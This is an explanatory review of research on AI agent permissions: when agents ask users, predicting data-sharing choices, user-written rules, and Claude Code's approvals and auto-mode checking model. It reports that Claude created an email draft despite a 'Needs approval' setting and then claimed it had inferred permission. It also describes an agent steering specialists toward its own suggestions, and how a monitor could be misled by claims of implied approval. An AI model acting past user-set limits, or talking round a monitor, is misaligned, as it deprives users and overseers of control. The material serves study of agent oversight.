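Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but could ask the user questions at any point. All ten asked less often than they had when judging the same scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 19% to 16%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Gemini had agreed with the students more than any other model, so a developer who relied on that score would have picked an agent that almost never asked.

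The models mostly had not found safer ways to do the work. Two reviewers examined a sample of cases where a model used the tool from the original proposal, and judged that about 95% of these actions were effectively the proposed one. The second test not only hid the proposed action but also used a different answer format and never mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't show why the models asked less. Pochampally warns against using judgments of described actions to estimate how often a working agent will check with its user.

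When a model asked, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This was enough in 117 of 120 cases where the model had simply asked for permission. It worked less often when the model had offered alternatives (65%) or asked about timing (33%), because "yes" does not answer "now or tomorrow?" An agent that needs both permission and a fact should make clear that it is asking for both.

Models did far better when a written rule settled the matter. One rule let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Pochampally tested three models on 96 cases of this kind and measured balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy when they should act and when they should ask. A model that always asks would score 50%. The three scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. In a separate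 test with models from five families, agents acted without the approval that a written policy required in only 2 of 600 runs.

The models' trouble with the Downloads folder therefore did not come from a general inability to follow rules. But the written rules came with all the facts the agent needed to apply them, and each rule stated when the agent could act and when it had to ask, whereas a user who writes "don't delete anything important" leaves the agent to decide what is important.

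## Predicting which personal data a user would let an agent share

Booking one flight can require a traveller's name, date of birth, passport number and card details. An agent that asked before sharing each item would save the traveller little work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tries to predict, from a person's earlier decisions, whether they would let an agent share a certain item of data with a certain tool, such as a booking service.

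Predicting which data a user would share began with smartphone app permissions. Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, estimated that an average user might have to set 100 or more of them. Their assistant asked a few questions, matched the user to a profile of like-minded people and recommended settings based on it. In a field study with 84 Android users, people adopted 79% of its recommendations, as Schaffhauser (2016) reports in *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings*. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, predicted single decisions from clues such as whether the app was visible when it asked for data. Their model matched 131 people's answers 96.8% of the time, compared with about 84% for the usual method of repeating a user's first answer.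 However, 53% of these people refused nearly everything or almost nothing, which made them easy to predict.

Predicting which data a user would let an agent share is harder than predicting which permissions they would grant on a phone, because a phone has a short, fixed list of permissions and an agent may need almost any fact about its user. Wu and colleagues' study covered 142 types of data.

### Training an imaginary assistant

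Wu and colleagues recruited 205 Americans online and asked them to imagine training a future personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions in which the assistant had a task and needed to pass data to a tool. They could choose to always share an item, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and every question warned that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

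People's willingness to share varied widely with the subject of the task and the tool involved. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the items in entertainment tasks but only 22.2% in finance. For travel tasks, they chose it 43.9% of the time with a calendar but 17.8% with a cloud drive, which held things like passport scans. Younger people and those who knew AI tools well tended to share more.

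The researchers counted it as oversharing when people granted a tool data it didn't need for the task. By that standard, nine in ten people overshared in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They often seem to have misunderstood what the tool needed. When people wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it was unnecessary.

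People also withheld data that a task needed, including passport information (54.0% of the time) and a child's name (65.1%). These refusals were less clearly mistakes, since a parent may prefer a failed booking to giving a tool their child's name. Wu and colleagues accept that many of the refusals were deliberate.

### Learning from the user and from similar people

The assistant combines two methods. One gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions as examples. Each example includes the user's request, the tool, the type of data and the user's answer. The program also adds a short description of the user, such as their age group and how much they value privacy. The model then predicts the user's answer to a new request and gives a confidence level. It needs no retraining, and it can guess about types of data that don't appear in the earlier decisions. For example,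 it might predict that someone who withholds their bank account number would also withhold a card's PIN.

The other method is collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use for recommendations. It fills gaps in one person's record with the decisions of people who have decided alike. Suppose an agent needs to know whether Dan would share a passport scan:

| | Calendar, to a travel tool | Location, to a weather tool | Passport scan, to a travel tool |
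|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Share | Share | Share |
| Ben | Share | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cara | Refuse | Share | Share |
| Dan | Share | Refuse | ? |

Count each "share" as 1 and each "refuse" as −1. To measure how alike two people are, multiply their answers to each request that both have answered, and take the average:

- Dan and Ana: (1 × 1 + −1 × 1) / 2 = 0
- Dan and Ben: (1 × 1 + −1 × −1) / 2 = 1
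- Dan and Cara: (1 × −1 + −1 × 1) / 2 = −1

Now weight each person's answer about the passport by their likeness to Dan:

0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2

The total is negative, so the method predicts that Dan would refuse, although two of the other three people shared their passport scan. Ben refused and has always agreed with Dan, while Cara shared hers and has always disagreed with him, so both count in favour of refusing. The evidence is thin because they have only two answers in common with Dan, and a real system needs many more people and requests.

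Wu and colleagues used a more elaborate version called LightGCN. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each user's list with those of the requests they have answered, and each request's list with those of the users who answered it. People who decide alike end up with similar lists. To predict whether a user would share the requested data, the program multiplies the user's and request's lists number by number and adds up the results. If the total is above a set threshold, it predicts that the user would share. Unlike the language model, LightGCN can't make predictions about types of data missing from the records.

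The researchers combined the methods by giving LightGCN's confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests, to the language model as extra examples. Adding the less confident predictions made the results worse, and the language model tended to follow the extra examples even when they were wrong.

### Three wrong decisions a day

Wu and colleagues tested the assistant on questions it had not seen. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much it knew about the person's earlier decisions:

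| What the assistant had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 earlier queries | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4–16 earlier queries | 85.1% |

The first few queries added 10.8 percentage points, which made the assistant better than an agent that shared everything. Such an agent would have scored 69.3%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were grants. With no history, the assistant scored lower than that. Combining the language model with LightGCN helped only a little, since the language model alone scored 84.4% and LightGCN alone 83.3%.

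If an agent faces 20 such decisions a day, 85.1% accuracy means about three wrong ones. The kinds of error differ, though. The assistant's precision was 92.8%, which is the proportion of the items it shared that the user would have shared. Its recall was 85.2%, the proportion of the items the user would have shared that it did share. With the same mix of grants and refusals as in the test, a typical day would look like this:

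| | User would share | User would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shares | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Assistant withholds | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The agent would wrongly share about one item a day and wrongly withhold about two. A user can usually supply a withheld item later but can't take back one that a tool has already received. The agent makes about 13 correct disclosures for every unwanted one. If each correct disclosure saves the user one question, the user avoids 13 interruptions for each leak. That trade-off may be worthwhile for film preferences, but probably not for medical records.

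The assistant can also decide only when it is confident and ask the user otherwise. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but it decides only 25.9% of requests. With 20 requests a day, it would decide about five, leave 15 to the user, and still be wrong about twice a week.

The assistant also predicted best where a mistake would matter least. Its accuracy was 100% for hobbies and interests, which nearly everyone was willing to share, but 59.1% for payment details, which it usually withheld even from tools the user would have trusted. It was right more than 90% of the time for 35.4% of users, but averaged 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. One user shared freely in smart-home, travel and health tasks but mostly refused in social, finance and shopping tasks. Accuracy for this user was 49.0%, because choices in one area poorly predicted choices in another.

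Wu and colleagues scored the assistant only on cases where people had answered "always share" or "never share". For data that the tasks needed, these made up about 45% of answers. In the other 55%, people wanted to be asked next time. The assistant learned when to share and when to withhold, but not when to ask. The 85.1% figure therefore covers only decisions that people were already willing to hand over, and a working agent would first have to identify those decisions.

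### Imagined requests and real ones

Nobody in Wu and colleagues' study gave up any real data or lost a service by refusing. People may decide differently when they do.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in the US and the UK whether they would allow imagined permission requests from popular apps. Some participants then looked up the settings on their own phones. They had chosen "allow" in the imagined case for 77% of the 472 permissions they had actually granted, with a closer match for calendars (88%) than for cameras (64%). The researchers could not check refusals in the same way because Android does not distinguish a permission the user has refused from one that no app has ever requested.

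Consequences may change how often people refuse. In the 2017 phone study, people answered questions about real requests on their phones, but their answers had no effect, and they refused 60% of the time. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) gave 37 people phones that enforced their answers for a week, and they refused only 24% of requests. Refusing was also less disruptive than on an ordinary phone, because the system kept apps running by sending them fake data, such as a loop of whale song instead of sound from the microphone. The two studies had different participants and covered different permissions, so consequences may not explain the whole drop.

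People's decisions remained predictable even when they had real consequences. The program on the phones matched 90% of their later answers, and a version the researchers later ran on a computer matched 95%, while repeating the first answer matched 80%. Most of the phone program's errors were granting permissions people didn't want to give, whereas Wu and colleagues' assistant more often withheld too much. The method may therefore work for real decisions, but an agent trained on imagined ones could be too strict, and its error rates could be quite different in real use.

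### Grants that people did not want

The assistant's human model treats a past grant as a sign that the user wanted to share, but people also grant permissions reluctantly or without noticing what they are giving away. In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks as they used their own phones. Participants granted 84% of requests, and right afterwards they were uncomfortable with about 10% of those grants. At the end, the researchers asked how they would feel if certain apps could access particular data. Unknown to the participants, the apps already could, and they were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of these cases. Some of the permissions dated from before the study, so this figure does not measure regret about recent decisions alone.

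People can also approve disclosures that they would not have made themselves. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people each wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother about work, and compared it with an agent's draft. Based on what participants later rated as harmful, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in their own messages. It would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. The researchers had chosen drafts that contained sensitive details, so a typical agent may leak less. But an assistant that learned from these approvals would predict that people were happy to share details they had left out of their own messages.

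Groschupp and colleagues tested more directly whether people stood by their decisions. They gave the language model GPT-4o a short statement of each person's attitude to privacy and had it decide the same requests. Where it disagreed with the person about whether to allow access, they showed the person its decision and its reasons. People then sided with the model 49% of the time and against it 42%, and were otherwise unsure. They were much readier to accept a stricter decision than a looser one:

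| Person's first decision | Model's decision | Person then agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Refuse | 60% |
| Refuse | Allow | 27% |

Some of these people may have noticed a real mistake, while others may have found the explanation persuasive. Groschupp and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart. To the extent that the grants were mistakes, high agreement with them is not a strength.

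Earlier decisions also helped less in this study than in Wu and colleagues' test. When the researchers gave GPT-4o up to eight of a person's decisions as examples, agreement did not improve, and the model became stricter. The model already had the person's written statement, so the examples may have added little. Wu and colleagues had also kept only answers that people wanted to apply every time, which are probably more consistent than single decisions about an app.

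An agent can account for doubtful grants of permission by requiring more confidence to share than to withhold. In one of Groschupp and colleagues' settings, GPT-4o needed 100% confidence to allow access but only 50% to refuse it. It then decided 64.3% of requests and never allowed anything the person had refused. However, 30% of its decisions were refusals of something the person had allowed. At 20 requests a day, that would mean about four unwanted refusals and seven questions to the user. The user might accept some of those refusals on reflection, but the agent can't find out which without asking.

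## Permission rules that people write for themselves

An agent has less need to predict what its user would allow when the user writes the rules. Some users of Electric Elves, for example, forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules spare users questions and stop unwanted actions before they happen. In this preregistered experiment, people who wrote rules got fewer questions than people who approved every action, but they let more overreach through.

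### Eighteen actions in one day

In August 2026, 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant for a day. It sorted their inbox in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Everyone saw the same 18 scripted actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

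Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions went ahead:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- A second group had a filter. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 had compared each action with the user's tasks in advance. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

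| | Approved every action | Had a filter | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the filter (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person than those who reviewed every action. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups, so the other two groups did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

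The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment. The gaps were even larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people in the original random assignment, so the later recruits do not explain the result. Only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules.

The rules saved little time in a single day. The rule writers spent about 98 seconds answering questions and 31 seconds writing the rules. After adjustment, they spent 12.9 seconds less in total than people who approved everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. On a similar second day, they would not have to write the rules again and might save about 44 seconds.

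### What the rules settled

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as questions:

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
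| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

In 133 of the 148 cases where overreach went through, the person had approved the action moments earlier. Only the other 15 happened because a rule allowed too much automatically.

The lounge pass is a typical example. When the assistant proposed buying it, 11 of the 34 people who reviewed every action agreed (32%), as did 17 of the 44 people with the filter (39%) and 19 of the 31 rule writers who were asked (61%). All three groups read the same description of the purchase.

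The 61% leaves out four rule writers who weren't asked because they had already chosen "allow" or "never" for spending. If all four had chosen "never", 19 of the 35 rule writers would still have bought the pass, or 54%. Across all seven overreach actions, rule writers approved 67% of those they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Counting each "allow" rule as an approval and each "never" rule as a refusal lowers the 67% to 60%, so only a small part of the gap arises because strict rule writers weren't asked.

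### A preference without a commitment

Yan interprets these results as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Someone who chooses "ask" prefers to decide case by case, but the choice settles nothing in advance, so the rule does not protect them from giving an approval they might later regret. Yan argues that "ask" postpones the decision, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

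This explains why the rules did so little by themselves, but not why the rule writers did worse than people with no rules, who had also left every decision until the last moment. If the rule writers had answered each question the way the group without rules did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group. The whole shortfall comes from the rule writers' greater readiness to say yes, and Yan acknowledges that the experiment cannot show what caused it.

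People's tacit rules may depend on details they can't foresee. Before the simulated day, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples, including buying "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". The rule writers were later asked about 56 overreach actions that matched an example to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. A lounge pass may seem more attractive on the way to a real or imagined flight than on a form. For someone whose wishes change this way, "ask" is the accurate rule.

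The four categories may also have been too coarse. A rule for spending had to cover both the ride the user needed and the lounge pass the user had not requested. A spending limit would not have separated them, because the ride cost more. A rule such as "spend money only on things I asked for" would have worked, but nobody could choose it.

The answers to the eight examples, two for each category, suggest that this explanation covers only some of the "ask" rules. In 66 cases, a rule writer gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of these cases ended in an "ask" rule. Narrower categories might have helped in those 53 cases. Another 51 "ask" rules came from people who had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples, and the remaining 10 came from people who had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach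 actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they could not know which actions would come up that day.

Coarse categories and unforeseen details can explain why people chose "ask", but not the extra approvals, because by then everyone was judging the same specific actions in the same circumstances. Tiredness is not a good explanation either, since the rule writers answered fewer questions than the group that approved everything.

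A third possibility is that setting some rules makes people feel protected, so they become less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, found something similar with personal information. They invited 132 students to join a campus networking site and asked them 40 questions, some of them intrusive. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group had less control over publication but also a lower risk of exposure, yet it answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. In a follow-up with 200 students, people who were sure of publication felt more in control and worried less about privacy, even when the site was open to professors as well as students.

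Of the three explanations, only this one predicts a difference between Yan's groups, but the evidence for it is indirect. Yan's rule writers did not report feeling more in control than the others. This counts against the explanation, though a single rating may miss a subtle effect. A better test would be to give some people ready-made "ask" rules and let others choose their own. If only the second group approved more overreach, choosing the rules would be the likely cause.

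Yan suggests that a permission form should show examples of the questions an agent will ask if the user chooses "ask". An agent could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. The agent would then ask fewer questions, but it would be learning from the same approvals that allowed the overreach. A user who buys one lounge pass on impulse might then confirm a rule that tells the agent to buy one on every trip.

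### Whether the approvals were mistakes

Yan defined overreach as action outside the day's tasks, so it could include actions that users welcomed. The clearest case is an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. 88% of the people asked to approve every action agreed to it, as did 84% of those with the filter and all 31 rule writers who were asked. If users generally want such calls, an agent that never makes them will score well on overreach but serve users slightly worse.

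One could also say that approval makes an action authorised, whatever the original request was. On that view, only the 15 actions that ran under "allow" rules happened without the user's consent at the time, and these users had consented in advance.

Yan also compared what happened with the answers each person gave before the day began. By this measure, people with the filter did 3.3 points better than the rule writers, but the difference was not reliable. The interval ran from 10.8 points in the filter's favour to 4.2 points in the rule writers' favour. Yan had predicted that rules would bring the outcome closer to people's earlier wishes, but they did not.

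The results therefore show that these rules gave weak protection against unrequested actions, but not that the rule writers disliked how their day turned out. People may also be more careful when a lounge pass costs $25 of their own money and the private messages are real. The experiment lasted about eleven minutes, so it could not show whether users would tighten their rules after a bad experience.

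### From plain words to an agent's tools

A rule such as "never delete anything" has no effect until software connects it to the agent's tools. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for outside services to describe what they offer. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts, but no central authority checks that these are complete or accurate.

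Yan built a program that sits between the agent and such a service. When the agent discovers a tool, the program gives the tool's description to Claude Sonnet 5, which labels what the tool can do, whether it handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The program stores the labels. When the agent later tries to use the tool, the program finds the user's rules for those labels and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest one. If no rule applies or the labels are uncertain, it asks the user.

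To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the instructions, then tested the model on the other 100. It identified the main action correctly for 90% of them and the complete set of actions for 69%. On all 120, it got the main action right 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple search for words like "delete".

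Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the remaining misses were tools the model had confidently mislabelled. The miss rate may be lower for ordinary tools. It could be higher for tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which Yan did not test.

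These errors did not affect the experiment with people, because Yan had assigned all 18 actions to categories by hand. In real use, the errors would weaken even a firm rule. Pochampally found that models follow a written rule almost perfectly when given all the facts, but here they lack information about what the tool does.

The labels also describe a tool in general rather than what the agent is about to do with it. For example, an email tool might archive or delete a message, depending on the input. A "never delete" rule also stops the agent from archiving if the tool's label includes deletion, and doesn't stop it from deleting if the label leaves deletion out.

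In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, a user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A language model turns this into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. Users still have to keep track of overlapping permissions, because if two cover the same days in a calendar, deleting one leaves the agent with access through the other.

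Commercial agents do not always follow the rule a user has chosen. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five of them in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When creating email drafts was set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. When asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

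An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, "ask" always led to a question. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling agents and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. That is a serious gap if people discover what they want only after seeing how a rule works.

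### Limits that differ from task to task

Yan's categories divide actions by their consequences, so one rule for sending information covers both a dinner invitation and a message about someone's health. People's willingness to hand over a task also depends on the area of life it belongs to. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the task completely. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

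| Area | Average | Wanted none of it done | Wanted all of it done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine areas and mental health the lowest. A designer could reasonably give an agent looser default rules for booking trips than for emotional support. But an average is a poor guide to what any one user wants. In personal finance, almost as many answers were at one end of the scale as at the other, so any single default would be badly wrong for many people.

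People's trust in the AI was closely related to how much they wanted to hand over. With other factors held constant, one more point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more desired automation. Privacy concern had no clear relationship with desired automation once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and the other factors. People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Even an agent that does a task perfectly could take away something its user enjoys.

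The survey is a limited guide to permissions because its tasks were hypothetical and most respondents knew AI well. Its main question was also about how much work an AI should do, which is different from what it may do without asking. For example, a traveller might want an agent to handle every step of a booking except the final payment.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Some wanted to approve the final step. One wanted the AI to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this "bounded autonomy" and describe it as a common preference.

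Yet only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. When Yan offered "ask" as one of three options, people chose it for 81% of their rules. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast resembles a finding by Bond and colleagues, whose MBA students ticked nearly twice as many objectives on a list as they had written down unaided. Many people who would choose "ask" on a form may not think to mention approval when they write an instruction, so an agent should not assume it can act without approval just because the instruction doesn't mention it.

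## Coding agents and the approvals their users give

Participants in Yan's experiment judged at most 18 actions in a simulated day, while someone who programs with an AI agent may have to judge dozens or hundreds in a real day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a software project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for the user's approval before each edit or command.

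Users nearly always approved Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who see one request after another stop reading them.

Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for business teams, and all users could turn it on by July 10. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode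 on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its health-privacy settings.

### What an approval reveals

It is hard to infer a user's unstated decision rule from a 97% approval rate alone, even though the approvals concern real actions on the user's own project. A careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

Other figures suggest that many users were not reading closely. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Part of the gap arises because a user who rejects a plan can say what to change and get a new one, so many of these rejections may have been requests for revisions. Programmers also tend to have opinions about how to approach a task, while a single command may mean little to them. An approved plan is still better evidence of what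 someone wants than an approved command, because the user was more likely to reject it.

The rules that users wrote were often as permissive as their approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. Someone who writes a rule for Python probably wants to stop approving harmless scripts and may never have considered that a script can also delete the project.

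Interruptions may be more informative than approvals. Users rarely interrupt an agent by reflex, so an interruption is a fairly clear sign that they object to something. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let every action run without an approval prompt in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

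### One dangerous command per session

To find out how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

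The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw it early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with a project they have worked on for months. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and an ordinary overreaching action is harder to spot.

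Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be working on riskier systems.

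The testers' results show how little an agent should learn from one approval. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a user wants a certain kind of command, which means odds of 9 to 1. After an approval, the odds become

new odds = old odds × P(approve | wanted) / P(approve | unwanted)

If the user approves every command they want, the result depends on how many unwanted ones they refuse:

| Share of unwanted commands the user refuses | Chance that the user wants the command, after one approval |
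|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 13.6% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the user is as inattentive as the testers were, an approval raises the probability by about one percentage point. Further approvals may add even less, because someone who clicked through the first prompt is likely to click through the next. Under the same assumptions, a single refusal would be conclusive.

### Training a model on approvals

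A developer could train a model to predict whether each user would approve a command, and then let it answer the prompts. If the developer scored it on agreement with users, a model that approved everything would get 97%. The study of testers shows what such a score would hide:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

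Auto mode matched the testers' decisions on 247 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 23%. The testers approved 86% of these commands, so a model that approved all of them would have matched their decisions at that rate.

A model that copies users' approvals could make worse decisions than the users. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied because they left out random inconsistency, but users' errors in approving commands are mostly in one direction. If about 86% of people approve a dangerous command, the best prediction for any one person is that they will approve it. A model that always acts on its best prediction would therefore drop the occasional refusals as noise, unless it could identify commands or users for which refusal was more likely than approval.

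Some designs learn from approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks the user for a decision. After each decision, the agent updates a formula with 13 inputs, such as the size of a change and how often the user has refused similar ones. For example, after the user approves five changes to a minor file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. In the demonstration, the agent runs actions that score above 0.90 silently, runs those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them in a summary, and asks the user about those below 0.20.

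Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the user wants fewer questions, and skips the approval step for low-risk plans. Claude Code users have an average approval rate of 97%, so most would probably qualify, whether or not they had read what they approved. They would then see fewer plans, even though plans are what they reject most often. However, Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help it discount hasty approvals, and it still asks about sensitive files. Shukla and colleagues tested it only on invented histories of 20 decisions, so their results do not show how it would respond to a real user's fatigue.

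An agent could instead aim for the approval that a user would give after careful thought. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early form of this idea in 2014. His "approval-directed agents" take the action that their overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Auto mode is more limited, since the agent picks the action and the checking model can only stop it. But it also tries to estimate a better judgment than a tired user would give.

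An agent can influence even the approvals that its users have thought about carefully. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An agent that learned from such choices would partly be learning its own earlier suggestions.

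### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the checking model. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written for particular commands. These can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask first. It then allows nearly all read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, which the user can usually review and undo later. In auto mode it ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command, such as those that allow Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

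For the remaining actions, the checking model compares the proposed command with what the user has written. It receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's earlier commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these because a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" might lead the checking model to make a bad decision. In tests, a version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

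The checking model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step.

It follows a default policy that users can extend in ordinary prose. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out four levels:

1. Some rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
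2. Other rules block destructive or risky actions unless something at the next two levels permits them. They cover such things as deleting cloud storage or changing a live website.
3. Exceptions permit particular actions that a rule of the second kind would block.
4. An explicit request from the user permits an action that would otherwise still be blocked at the second level.

Users can add to the first three levels. They can also describe their working environment, for example by naming the servers their company trusts. By default, the checking model treats only the current project and the places where the project's code is already stored as trusted.

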